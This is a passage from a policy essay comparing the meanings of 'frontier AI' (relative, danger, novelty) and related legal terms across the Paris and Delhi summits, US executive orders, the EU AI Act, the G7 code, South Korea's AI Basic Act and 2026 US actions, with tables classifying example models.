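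SB 53 requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework", which gives a statutory name to a kind of document that companies had started writing voluntarily.

### The Paris and Delhi summits

Frontier AI was no longer central to the declarations of later summits. The Paris statement of February 2025, reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), is on "Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet" and covers the public interest, digital divides and a more diverse AI ecosystem. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025), described the text as building on the Bletchley and Seoul summits, but the emphasis had shifted from a few powerful models to who benefits from AI generally.

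The signatories had changed too. Business Standard (2025) counted 58 countries plus the European Union and the African Union. China, which had stayed out of the Seoul Declaration, signed this one. The United States and the UK refused. The UK had done more than any other government to promote "frontier AI", and this was the first summit declaration to give it a less prominent place.

The wider framing had more support a year later in Delhi. Bhavsar (2026) reports in *AI Impact Summit 2026* that 88 countries, including the United States, the UK and China, adopted the declaration. Its seven pillars cover topics such as access to AI resources, secure and trusted systems, economic growth, science and skills. The preamble, printed in NewsX's *What Is Delhi AI Declaration Signed by US, Russia, China* (2026), refers to sharing AI's benefits with all humanity.

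The term survived in Delhi in the name of a separate set of promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes them as voluntary and lists them under safety. The first, however, is a commitment to work together on evidence about how people actually use AI, to inform policy, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*. The participants include "global frontier AI companies" and Indian innovators. "Frontier" describes some of the companies taking part, and the commitment doesn't require anyone to judge whether their models are dangerous.

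Researchers and officials concerned with safety kept the older emphasis. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of an international meeting that May, opens with the rapid advance of "frontier AI systems". It also mentions revenue from frontier models, which had grown by over 400% in a year, and so treats them as a business as much as a danger.

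### Chinese usage

The usual Chinese word for "frontier" in this context is *qianyan* (前沿), literally "front edge". Chinese writers apply it to any leading field of science or technology, as English speakers do with "cutting-edge". It does not by itself suggest danger, and it lacks some associations of the English word, which Making Science Public links to American stories of the Wild West and *Star Trek*. Chinese uses a different word for a border region or a land awaiting settlers. *Qianyan* therefore suits the relative usage, and the neutral Chinese examples from 2018 and 2019 are unsurprising.

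More recently, Chinese researchers have also used the term for severe risks. In 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, produced a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. The laboratory applied it to existing models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). For each threat, the laboratory considers the environment in which people deploy a model, the source of the threat, such as someone who might misuse the model, and the capability that makes harm possible, such as skill at biology.

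The laboratory examined seven areas of risk, among them cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research by AI systems, and strategic deception. Google DeepMind's list is very similar. The report also calls the dangers "frontier risks", so the adjective describes the harm as well as the model, though *qianyan* itself carries no warning.

This is good evidence that Chinese and Western safety researchers share a vocabulary and many of the same worries. It is weaker evidence of the Chinese government's position, because a laboratory's framework doesn't bind other developers. Beijing endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, but the hosts drafted that text, so the endorsement doesn't show that Chinese officials would choose the term "frontier AI" for their own rules.

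### Pacing the frontier

In 2026 people also used the word in arguments about how fast AI should advance. An open letter was titled "Pacing the Frontier", and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, titled an essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". In both titles, "frontier" means the point that AI development has reached, which developers can push forward quickly or slowly, rather than a list of models.

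The two uses call for different policies. A law about a class of models need not limit the pace of development. Under SB 53, for example, a company that publishes its framework and reports its incidents may train a successor as soon as it likes. A policy about pace would limit how soon, or by how much, the next model can surpass the last. It would also need the class of models to identify which developers it applied to. Under the relative usage, if development slowed, today's leading models would remain frontier AI for longer without becoming any more dangerous.

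### Why the term spread

"Frontier AI" is shorter than official alternatives such as "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" and "dual-use foundation model", which makes it easier to use in the name of a taskforce. Making Science Public suggests that "frontier" also attracts attention because it can evoke innovation or danger. Companies had a further reason to like the term, since a firm that says it builds frontier models implies that it is among the best. That would help explain why so many used the word in the names of their safety policies, though none has given this as a reason.

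Governments probably cared more that most firms would be exempt. In March 2023 the UK had said that specific rules for foundation models would be premature and might stifle innovation. Prominent researchers and company heads then publicly warned of catastrophe. Few companies could afford the rapidly growing amounts of compute needed to train the most capable models, and Ritchie and colleagues describe the resulting argument that governments could intervene in a handful of the riskiest models and leave most AI companies unaffected. A minister could therefore take the warnings seriously and keep a business-friendly policy. Sunak did roughly that, calling for government testing while insisting that the UK would not "rush to regulate".

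The term then became convenient because others had accepted it. Companies had named the Forum after it, and officials could reuse wording that governments, including those of the United States and China, had already endorsed. Ritchie and colleagues conclude that the term was "useful enough to gain currency". Anderljung, one of the three, also led the July white paper, so he was partly judging his own idea. The signatures are independent evidence, but fairly weak evidence that the signatories believed in the idea, because nobody who signed at Bletchley or Seoul took on a legal duty.

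The British case suggests that the exemption appealed to politicians even when they did not use the word "frontier". Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and the new government's first legislative programme used similar language. The government had not passed such a law when Ritchie and colleagues published their history in 2025.

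## The different meanings of "frontier" and the models they include

Labour's manifesto promise selects models by rank, since it covers only the most powerful ones. The white paper of July 2023 had selected them by the harm they could do. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) reviews several definitions of frontier AI and concludes that there is still no agreed one. Most of them, though, are versions of three meanings:

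- In the relative meaning, a frontier model is among the most capable at a given time.
- In the danger meaning, a frontier model could cause severe harm, whatever its rank.
- In the novelty meaning, a frontier model has capabilities that regulators do not yet understand, and it leaves the category once they do.

The India paper also lists training compute as a criterion. But lawmakers can set a compute threshold to catch the leading models, the dangerous ones or the unfamiliar ones, so compute is a way of finding frontier models rather than a separate meaning of "frontier".

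### The relative meaning

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, uses "frontier AI" for systems that are more advanced than nearly all others at the time. He uses a separate term, "high-risk systems", for dangerous ones, because he doesn't expect the two groups to match perfectly. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) likewise treats frontier AI as the part of general-purpose AI at or near the state of the art. A model can be general without being frontier, because generality refers to the range of tasks it can do.

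The UK government's discussion paper for the Bletchley summit required a frontier model to "match or exceed" what "today's most advanced models" could do. "Today's" is ambiguous. If it refers to October 2023, the threshold stays at GPT-4's level and almost every recent model meets it. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, the GPT-4 of March 2023 scores about 126 and GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of OpenAI's 2025 flagship, about 141. The government presumably meant the threshold to move, since its summit guide promised work on where the frontier was and where it might advance to.

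A relative definition also needs a limit on how far a model can trail the best one and still count as frontier. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the US think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) defines frontier models as the state of the art and names seven, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. Sexton doesn't explain how far behind the leader the weakest of these may be, so two people could accept the definition and draw up different lists.

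The Frontier Model Forum uses a more exact rule for membership. Its *Our mission* page defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all other models "widely deployed for at least 12 months". The comparison can use ordinary performance tests or assessments of high-risk capabilities. The definition is relative in both cases, because the high-risk assessments only rank models and don't require a particular level of danger. The Forum deliberately set the bar below the state of the art so that more organisations could contribute. Its 2023 launch announcement, *Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI launch Frontier Model Forum*, had required a model to exceed the most advanced existing ones, which, read literally, no existing model can do.

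GPT-5 shows how the Forum's 12-month rule works. On Epoch's scores it was the most capable model from August 2025 until Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November. The rule compares GPT-5 only with other models that have been out for a year, so it remains a frontier model until Gemini 3 Pro reaches that age on 18 November 2026. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scores between the two and would leave the category on the same day. Neither model will have changed. (The dates are only illustrative, because Epoch's margins of error are wide enough to alter the order and the Forum doesn't prescribe Epoch's index.)

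*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly includes any general-purpose model or system no more than a year behind the best. It recommends a basic level of outside auditing for frontier AI in general and, in the near term, a stricter level for the companies closest to the top. The one-year cutoff therefore matters less than it would if both levels started there.

### The danger meaning

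Under the danger meaning, whether a model is "frontier" depends on the harm it could cause, regardless of how many other models are better. Such a definition needs a fixed standard for how much harm counts as severe and how much the model must contribute to it. The best-known example is the July 2023 white paper's definition, though it covers only foundation models.

Some definitions mention danger without requiring it. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) defines a frontier model as one that is "cutting-edge, state-of-the-art, or highly capable", and adds that such models may have capabilities that pose severe risks. Since the risks are only a possibility, a harmless model qualifies if it is capable enough. The "or" means that a highly capable model also qualifies if it is some way behind the most advanced models.

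### The novelty meaning

*Legal Considerations* describes a definition with an "epistemic element", which depends on what people know. It would separate well-understood models, which pose only known risks, from poorly understood ones that might pose unfamiliar risks. The paper's precedent is the US Toxic Substances Control Act, which forbids companies to manufacture a "new chemical substance" without a licence. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of chemicals that companies make or have made in the United States, and any chemical missing from the list is new. The rule applies to a new chemical even if nobody has shown that it is harmful. A chemical on the list may also be dangerous, but regulators already know about it.

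An AI regulator could keep a similar list of models that it understands. Any other model would count as frontier until the regulator understood its capabilities and risks. This definition matches the ordinary sense of "frontier" as the edge of known territory. It would also let regulators treat unforeseen dangers separately from those they can already measure.

Two differences between models and chemicals weaken the analogy. A chemical goes on the list because someone has manufactured it, which is easy to establish, whereas a model would go on its list only when someone decided that they understood it. A chemical also keeps the same structure, while users can fine-tune a model or connect it to new tools. *Legal Considerations* accepts that a novelty definition might be hard to apply. A law would probably need either a proxy for unknown capabilities or a set process for a regulator to classify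 models.

Training compute has already served as such a proxy. *Legal Considerations* attributes the choice of 10^26 operations in Biden's executive order and SB 1047 partly to novelty, because the most capable models of the time had used 5 × 10^25 or fewer. A model above the threshold would have been a large step beyond any known model. A fixed threshold stops indicating novelty once a few models have crossed it.

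### Why the meanings separate

A relative definition of "frontier" always covers at least one model, because some model is always the most capable. This would be true even if every model were harmless.

The danger category can be empty, and the white paper did not claim that the models of July 2023 belonged in it. Once one model qualifies, the category tends to grow, because new models usually keep the abilities of older ones and developers with less money catch up. The UK government's 2023 foresight paper, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, expected open-source models to keep improving behind the frontier. The category can also shrink if people get better at defending themselves, since a model that finds flaws in software is less dangerous once its targets have fixed them. Sexton reports that in spring 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI limited access to their latest models so that selected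 organisations could repair their software sooner.

If "frontier" is defined by novelty, the number of models it covers depends on whether regulators learn about models faster than companies release them. The category could be nearly empty while several dangerous models were on sale if regulators learned quickly, or it could still include models that nobody had used for years if they were slow.

The relative and danger meanings of "frontier" overlap most when a dangerous capability first appears. Ritchie and colleagues argue that, given how the industry is organised, general-purpose frontier systems will often be the first to develop such capabilities. This is a good reason for regulators to watch the leading models, but it is little help in predicting which models will have the same capability a year later.

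### Five hard cases

The table applies each meaning to five kinds of model. Under the danger meaning, whether a model counts as frontier always depends on what it can do, so the entries in that column are conditional.

| Case | Relative meaning | Danger meaning | Novelty meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's leading model | No, if it must match the current leaders; yes for a further year under a 12-month margin | Yes, if it was dangerous when it led and defences have not caught up | No, once regulators understand it |
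| An open-weight model a few months behind the leaders | No, if it must match them; yes under a 12-month margin | Yes, if it has a dangerous capability | Unclear: its abilities may be familiar, but users can modify it |
| A small specialised biology model | No, unless the definition covers specialised fields | Yes, if it could contribute to severe harm and the definition covers narrow models | Yes, until regulators know what it can design |
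| A model used only inside the company that made it | Yes, if it is capable enough, though outsiders may be unable to check | Yes, if staff or a thief could cause severe harm with it, or it could do so by itself | Yes for regulators, perhaps not for the company |
| An older model with added tools | No for the model; possibly yes for the whole system | Yes, if the tools make severe harm possible | No for the model; yes for an unfamiliar combination |

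An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the parameters, so that anyone can download and run it. On Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson estimated on 29 May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The lag was equivalent to 8 points on the Capabilities Index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months.

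The lag varies with the test. In Epoch's test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly, open-weight models were about seven months behind. *How far behind are open models* finds, by comparing public and private tests, that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same were true of Epoch's index, the average lag would be nearly eight months. The best open-weight models would still be frontier models under the Forum's definition, which allows a lag of a year, though not under a strict reading of "match or exceed".

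Under the danger meaning, an open-weight model warrants, if anything, stricter treatment than a closed one. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023) pointed out that nobody can withdraw an open model with dangerous capabilities. The novelty meaning gives no clear answer. Regulators may know roughly what the model can do from studying leading models, especially if its developer trained it on a leading model's answers (distillation), but they can't know what thousands of users will turn it into.

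Definitions limited to general-purpose AI, including those of the Forum and Brundage and colleagues, exclude the biology model, even though a model can be dangerous without being good at many things. The white paper's definition has the same limit, as Bristows' *The AI Safety Summit and frontier AI* observes. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), by contrast, includes models at the frontier of specialised fields, so a small program could qualify by being the best at designing proteins, even if it couldn't write a sentence.

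A model that a company keeps for its own use may be the most capable in the world. If it counts as one of "today's most advanced models", a strict reading could exclude every model on public sale from the category without the public knowing. The Forum avoids this by comparing models only with others in wide use, while still letting the hidden model qualify. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine internal use, because a model can do harm without reaching a customer. A law that used the novelty meaning would have to specify who must be unfamiliar with the model, since the company may have studied it for months before any regulator hears of it.

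Tools make it unclear whether the definition applies to a model alone or to the whole system built around it. The UK government's discussion paper describes "scaffolds", programs that have a model make a plan and carry it out step by step with tools such as a web browser. A scaffold leaves the model unchanged and costs very little compared with training. In 2023, such systems could already help with chemical synthesis by searching the web and writing code for robotic equipment. Adding a scaffold to an old model may therefore create a much more capable system without producing a new model.

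Sexton classes OpenAI Codex, Claude Cowork and OpenClaw, which can operate a computer for their users, as agentic systems rather than frontier models, and warns that rules for models won't cover them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* includes agents built on frontier models, and lets the boundary shift with the tools and permissions people give them. This definition probably reflects danger better, but a developer can't know in advance every tool its customers will connect. The roundtable chairs at Bletchley thought there were too many possible combinations to anticipate the results before release.

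### When the argument and the rule use different meanings

The UK government meant to select AI systems for the Bletchley summit by risk, but the diagram in its discussion paper did so only for narrow AI, which was in scope if it had dangerous capabilities and out of scope if it was low-risk. The organisers selected foundation models by rank instead, excluding those behind the frontier without mentioning their risk. A general-purpose model that trailed the leaders was therefore out of scope even if it was as dangerous as a biology program that was in scope.

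This did little harm at a two-day meeting in 2023, when few people thought that models behind the leaders were the main worry, but it would matter much more in a statute. Suppose legislators argue that a model able to help an amateur make a biological weapon needs strict safeguards, and then impose them only on models that match the current leaders. The law would probably cover the first model with this ability, then stop covering it when better models appeared, even though it was no safer. An open-weight model might reach a similar general level four to eight months after the first, and if the leading models had improved by then, the law would never have covered it.

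*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* calls this sort of failure "governance misspecification", in which a legal term stands in for a goal but stops matching it over time. Its example is US export controls on "high-performance computers" in the 1990s. The term suggested machines that were exceptional for their time, but the rule used a fixed threshold, initially 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon improved so much that officials had to update the figure six times within a decade, while the controls became less effective at keeping computing power from US adversaries.

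The reverse mistake is to promise a law for a few leading companies and then define its scope by how dangerous a model is. Such a law might cover only a few companies at first, but if dangerous capabilities spread, it would cover many more, possibly including small firms and universities that had supported it because they expected to be exempt. Covering them might be the right policy, but the argument that the law would affect only a few companies wouldn't justify it.

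Some policy documents also confuse novelty with rank. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that acceptable levels of risk are hard to set for frontier AI because there is little historical data and failures may be unprecedented. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of discussions linked to the Paris summit, reports much the same view and describes frontier systems as novel "by definition". Under the Forum's own definition they needn't be, since GPT-5 still qualified after more than a year of public use. If a rule is justified by ignorance, it should be relaxed as evidence accumulates, but a definition based on rank provides no way to do this.

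The claim "frontier AI poses severe risks" depends on which meaning is used. In the relative meaning, it is about the leading models and testing could show it to be false, but in the danger meaning it is nearly true by definition. The open question is then whether any model belongs in the category. A speaker who switches between the two meanings can make something true by definition look like a finding about the leading models. A critic can make the opposite mistake by showing that one leading model is harmless and concluding that no model is dangerous.

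Lawmakers can still use more than one meaning of "frontier" if each serves a separate purpose. Regulators could use rank to decide which new models to examine first, and the results to decide which of those must keep their safeguards after better models appear. A specialised or older model could come under the same duties if tests showed it to be equally dangerous. This would cost more than a single threshold and would depend on safety tests that are still unreliable.

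## Terms other policymakers chose instead

Several governments have written rules or guidance for much the same models without calling them frontier AI. On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, President Biden signed an executive order on "dual-use foundation models", and the G7 countries published a code of conduct for "advanced AI systems". The EU's 2024 AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". *Legal Considerations* treats such phrases as different attempts to address the same problem, that the most advanced systems are harder to regulate than simpler ones. But the phrases cover different models, and some of the definitions don't match what the label suggests.

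### "Dual-use foundation model" in Executive Order 14110

"Dual-use" comes from export control, where it describes goods with both civilian and military uses. Biden didn't explain in his order why he chose the term, but the order's legal basis may be part of the reason. He imposed the reporting duties under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, and "dual-use" sounds more like a security category than "frontier" does.

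The official text, the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines a dual-use foundation model as one that:

- learned from broad data, generally through self-supervision (predicting parts of the data from other parts, so that nobody has to label it);
- has parameters numbering in the tens of billions or more;
- suits many different uses;
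- performs at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, public health or public safety, or would do so after easy modification.

The order gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in a wide range of targets; and escaping human control through deception. The list isn't exhaustive, since the order introduces it with "such as". The July white paper's list of dangerous capabilities is almost the same, but it adds personalised disinformation and leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons.

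The order's definition is a version of the danger meaning. Unlike the relative usage of "frontier AI", it covers older models that are still dangerous and excludes a harmless market leader. It differs from the white paper's definition mainly in setting a minimum size, so a model with five billion parameters is excluded even if it can do everything on the list.

A company planning a model can't easily apply this definition, because nobody can judge "high levels of performance" before training. Biden therefore told the Department of Commerce to define technical conditions for the reporting duties and to update them regularly. Until it did, the duties applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained primarily on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins.

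The biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one. The order gives no reason, but a model trained on genomes could be dangerous in biology even if it were far smaller than a chatbot. By the rule of thumb for language models, a sequence model with 10 billion parameters would reach 10^23 operations after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens. The developer of such a model would have had to report it, even though it probably wouldn't meet the order's own definition, since its data are narrow and it has few uses outside biology. The interim rule therefore included specialised biology models, which the white paper's definition of frontier AI left out.

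*Legal Considerations* points out that the interim threshold alone determined whether a general-purpose model had to be reported. A developer had to report a harmless model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations but not a dangerous one trained with 5 × 10^25. The report had to cover planned and current training, who held the model's parameters, how the company protected them from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and harmful behaviour. Until the government's standards agency, NIST, issued guidance on such tests, companies had to include any results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication.

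The order also covered hardware, which definitions of frontier AI do not. Anyone with a computing cluster had to report its location and capacity if it was in a single data centre, had fast internal connections and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would take a little under 12 days to perform 10^26 operations. Biden also asked for regulations that would make US cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models with potential for malicious cyber activity. The interim test for those models was also 10^26 operations, but on a cluster of that capacity, so the order had two names for models above almost the same threshold.

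President Trump rescinded the order through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records. Another order that month directed officials to review everything agencies had done under the rescinded order (Federal Register, 2025). In *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado identifies Grok 3 as the first model to pass 10^26 operations. xAI released it a few weeks after the order was rescinded. If Maldonado is right, no general-purpose model on the market crossed the interim threshold while the order was in force. The order could still have produced useful information, because companies had to report training before they released a model.

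### "General-purpose AI model with systemic risk" in the EU AI Act

The EU's label names a kind of risk, but the main test for the category compares capabilities.

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It ties "systemic risk" to the capabilities of the strongest such models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of foreseeable harm to things like public health, security or fundamental rights. It must also be able to spread through the products that other companies build on the model. The risk is called "systemic" because one flawed model could cause trouble in thousands of applications at once.

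A model belongs in the category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This is the relative meaning of frontier AI, in nearly the same wording that the UK used at Bletchley. Maldonado approves of the definition because it refers to the most advanced models instead of a fixed figure. EU legislators thus took being among the most capable as sufficient evidence of systemic risk, so a leading model that turned out to be harmless would still qualify.

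Article 51 of the Act also sets a fixed figure. Regulators presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the general threshold in Biden's order. The developer may rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. *Legal Considerations* describes the EU threshold as sufficient but not necessary for classifying a model, though it isn't quite sufficient, because developers can rebut the presumption.

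A model below the threshold can still enter the category if tests and benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities or if the European Commission designates it. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, but it must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models already in the category. Suppose one company trains a mediocre model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and another trains an excellent one with 8 × 10^24. In the EU, the first company can argue that its model should be excluded, and the Commission can designate the second company's model. Biden's interim threshold allowed neither adjustment and would have exempted both models.

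When making a designation, the Commission considers seven criteria in Annex XIII, including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, performance on benchmarks, and the numbers of registered business users in the EU and registered end users. A model might therefore qualify partly because it is popular, although popularity has no bearing on whether it is frontier AI in either usage. *Legal Considerations* says that counting users can be reasonable, since some models may do harm in proportion to how many people use them, but it questions whether the number of users indicates enough about risk to define a category by itself.

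Article 51(3) lets the Commission amend the compute threshold and add benchmarks and indicators when algorithms or hardware become more efficient. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a rule made under powers the legislature granted in advance, but can't use one to replace the Act's basic definition. Biden's order gave the Department of Commerce more freedom by letting it choose different technical conditions, which didn't have to be based on compute.

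*Legal Considerations* concludes that the EU category probably covers considerably more models than either definition in Biden's order. It also covers models that nobody would now call frontier AI in the relative sense. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training compute was about twice the EU threshold, so a similar model put on the EU market today would initially be presumed to fall into the category.

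The EU's definition also covers a broader range of harms. It includes harms to fundamental rights, which are absent from the white paper's account of severe risks and from the examples in Biden's order. However, according to Maldonado, the EU's code of practice, which sets out how developers can comply, narrows systemic risk to four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. That list is close to the one in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, so a company preparing for the EU's rules would study much the same dangers as one that had promised to manage "frontier" risks.

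### The G7, the International AI Safety Report, Congress and South Korea

The G7's Hiroshima Process, which produced the code of conduct of October 2023, uses "advanced AI systems" to mean the most advanced systems, including the most advanced foundation models and generative AI. The code sets no compute threshold and doesn't specify how far behind the best a system can be and still count. The phrase is a plainer way to express the relative meaning of "frontier AI", but it refers to systems, so it can include the tools around a model. The G7 also asks developers to consider harmful bias and threats to democratic values, whereas the Bletchley organisers had left bias to other forums. The G7 gave no reason for preferring the phrase.

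The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that many governments support, is about "general-purpose AI", meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* distinguishes between defining AI in order to build it, to study its effects, and to regulate it. The safety report's term is for studying AI, so it doesn't need a sharp boundary. It includes small and outdated models as long as they are general. The report still uses the word "frontier" because it concentrates on risks that emerge at the frontier of capabilities.

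US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chose "advanced artificial intelligence system" for their 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the term covers any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The bill doesn't seem to require a broad data set or general output, as California's SB 53 does, so a purely scientific model would count if its training passed that threshold. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, which is a much harder route than the EU's.

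The proposed duties are the strictest of the group, although the label sounds milder than "systemic risk" or "dual-use". Developers would have to hand over code, training data and parameters on request for government testing. They could not release a covered model, even openly, without complying, and would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day for a violation. Testers would look for loss of control, weaponisation and "scheming behavior", as well as serious erosion of civil liberties and competition.

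South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, has two categories that people could easily confuse with the EU's. "High-impact AI" is defined by use and covers systems that may significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights in listed fields such as healthcare, energy and hiring, so even a simple program can qualify. The EU's "high-impact capabilities" refers to how capable a model is, regardless of where it is used. The Korean counterpart to frontier AI is a separate provision that sets safety duties for systems above a training compute threshold. The legislature left the threshold to a government decree, which set it at 10^26 operations and allowed for further criteria.

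### The US order of June 2026

After Biden's order was revoked, the federal government returned to the word "frontier". Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), uses the term "covered frontier model" but contains no compute threshold. It directs agencies to develop, within 60 days, a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the level at which a model qualifies. The director of the National Security Agency makes the decision after consulting other officials.

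This definition keeps the danger meaning but limits it to hacking. A model that could help an amateur make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. The test measures capability directly, which avoids some of the problems of using compute as a proxy. But because the process is classified, outsiders may not know what the threshold is or which models meet it. Developers can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.

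All of this is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. Keeping the threshold secret therefore does less harm than it would in a law with penalties. Trump dropped Biden's label, but the Congressional Research Service notes that some of his order's tasks resemble those in Biden's, and that the order treats advanced systems as potential "dual-use tools".

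Two days later, two members of the House released a draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which also regulates "frontier models". According to Mondaq, the draft defines them by broad training data, generality of output and more than 10^26 operations, much as California does. Within one week, two federal documents had used nearly the same term for groups of models that might barely overlap.

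### "Super intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that far surpasses people at almost everything. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill uses "artificial superintelligence" in that sense, and would have the government plan for its possible arrival, with nationalisation as one option.

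Trump's order defines the term quite differently. Its text, in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives "Super Intelligence" the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in a federal statute. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people, so it would include a program that recommends films. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* calls a definition "extending" when it stretches a term beyond its ordinary meaning. The order's definition is a striking example because it applies a term for the most powerful AI imaginable to all AI.

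According to the order, official language should reflect the "transformative capabilities" of the technology and the opportunities it creates. Its evidence concerns "today's frontier systems", which it describes as doing much more than imitating human intelligence. Even if that is true of the leading systems, it doesn't justify renaming other systems, such as film recommenders. The Hindustan Times describes the aim as improving public opinion of AI, and cites a poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails. Trump called "super" "the best word of all", as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

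The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and leaders of six technology companies signed on the same day, is subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes a one-page request for internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and an independent board committee. The accord's title uses "super intelligence", but its requests are addressed to "every company that is training and deploying frontier models", as quoted in Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). The law firm's summary mentions no definition of either term. The executive order's definition of "super intelligence", which would cover nearly all software that makes predictions, applies only to that order, and the order doesn't refer to the accord.

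The phrase has also been used in diplomacy. Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. In a statement the next day, China called the same talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. Neither announcement seems to have included a definition. The two governments may not have needed one to agree to talk, but they would need one to exchange warnings about a particular class of systems.

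### Classifying a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP

The table shows how each definition would classify a hypothetical general-purpose language model in late 2026, treating Biden's order as if it were still in force. The model has 500 billion parameters and was trained on about 16.7 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, its training took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is five times the EU's threshold and half the threshold in Biden's order. That much compute is realistic, since Epoch AI's estimate for Llama 3.1 405B is only a little lower.

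| Term | Does the model count? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use foundation model, main definition | Only if it is good at seriously dangerous tasks, or easy to modify so that it is | Capability; it is large and general enough |
| Dual-use foundation model, interim threshold | No | Compute below 10^26 |
| General-purpose AI model with systemic risk (EU) | Yes, unless the developer rebuts the presumption | Compute above 10^25, then comparison with the most advanced models |
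| Advanced AI system (G7) | Probably not | Comparison with the most advanced systems |
| General-purpose AI (International AI Safety Report) | Yes | Range of tasks |
| Advanced artificial intelligence system (Hawley–Blumenthal) | No | Compute below 10^26 |
| South Korea's compute provision | No | Compute below 10^26 |
| High-impact AI (South Korea) | Depends on the product | The field in which someone uses it |
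| Covered frontier model (US order of June 2026) | Only if its cyber capabilities are high enough | Classified tests |
| Super Intelligence (US order of September 2026) | Yes | It is AI |

Some of these answers depend on the date. *Legal Considerations* reports that the most capable models in 2024 had used 5 × 10^25 FLOP or less, so this model could have been among the world's best that year. The G7's phrase would then have covered it, and its developer would have struggled to convince the Commission that it was inferior to the most advanced models. By late 2026 the developer has a better case, since leading models have improved a great deal, but it would have to show that its model is less capable, not just that rivals have larger compute budgets. The result under the 10^26 thresholds is the same in both years, even though the model might have been as advanced as any on sale in 2024.

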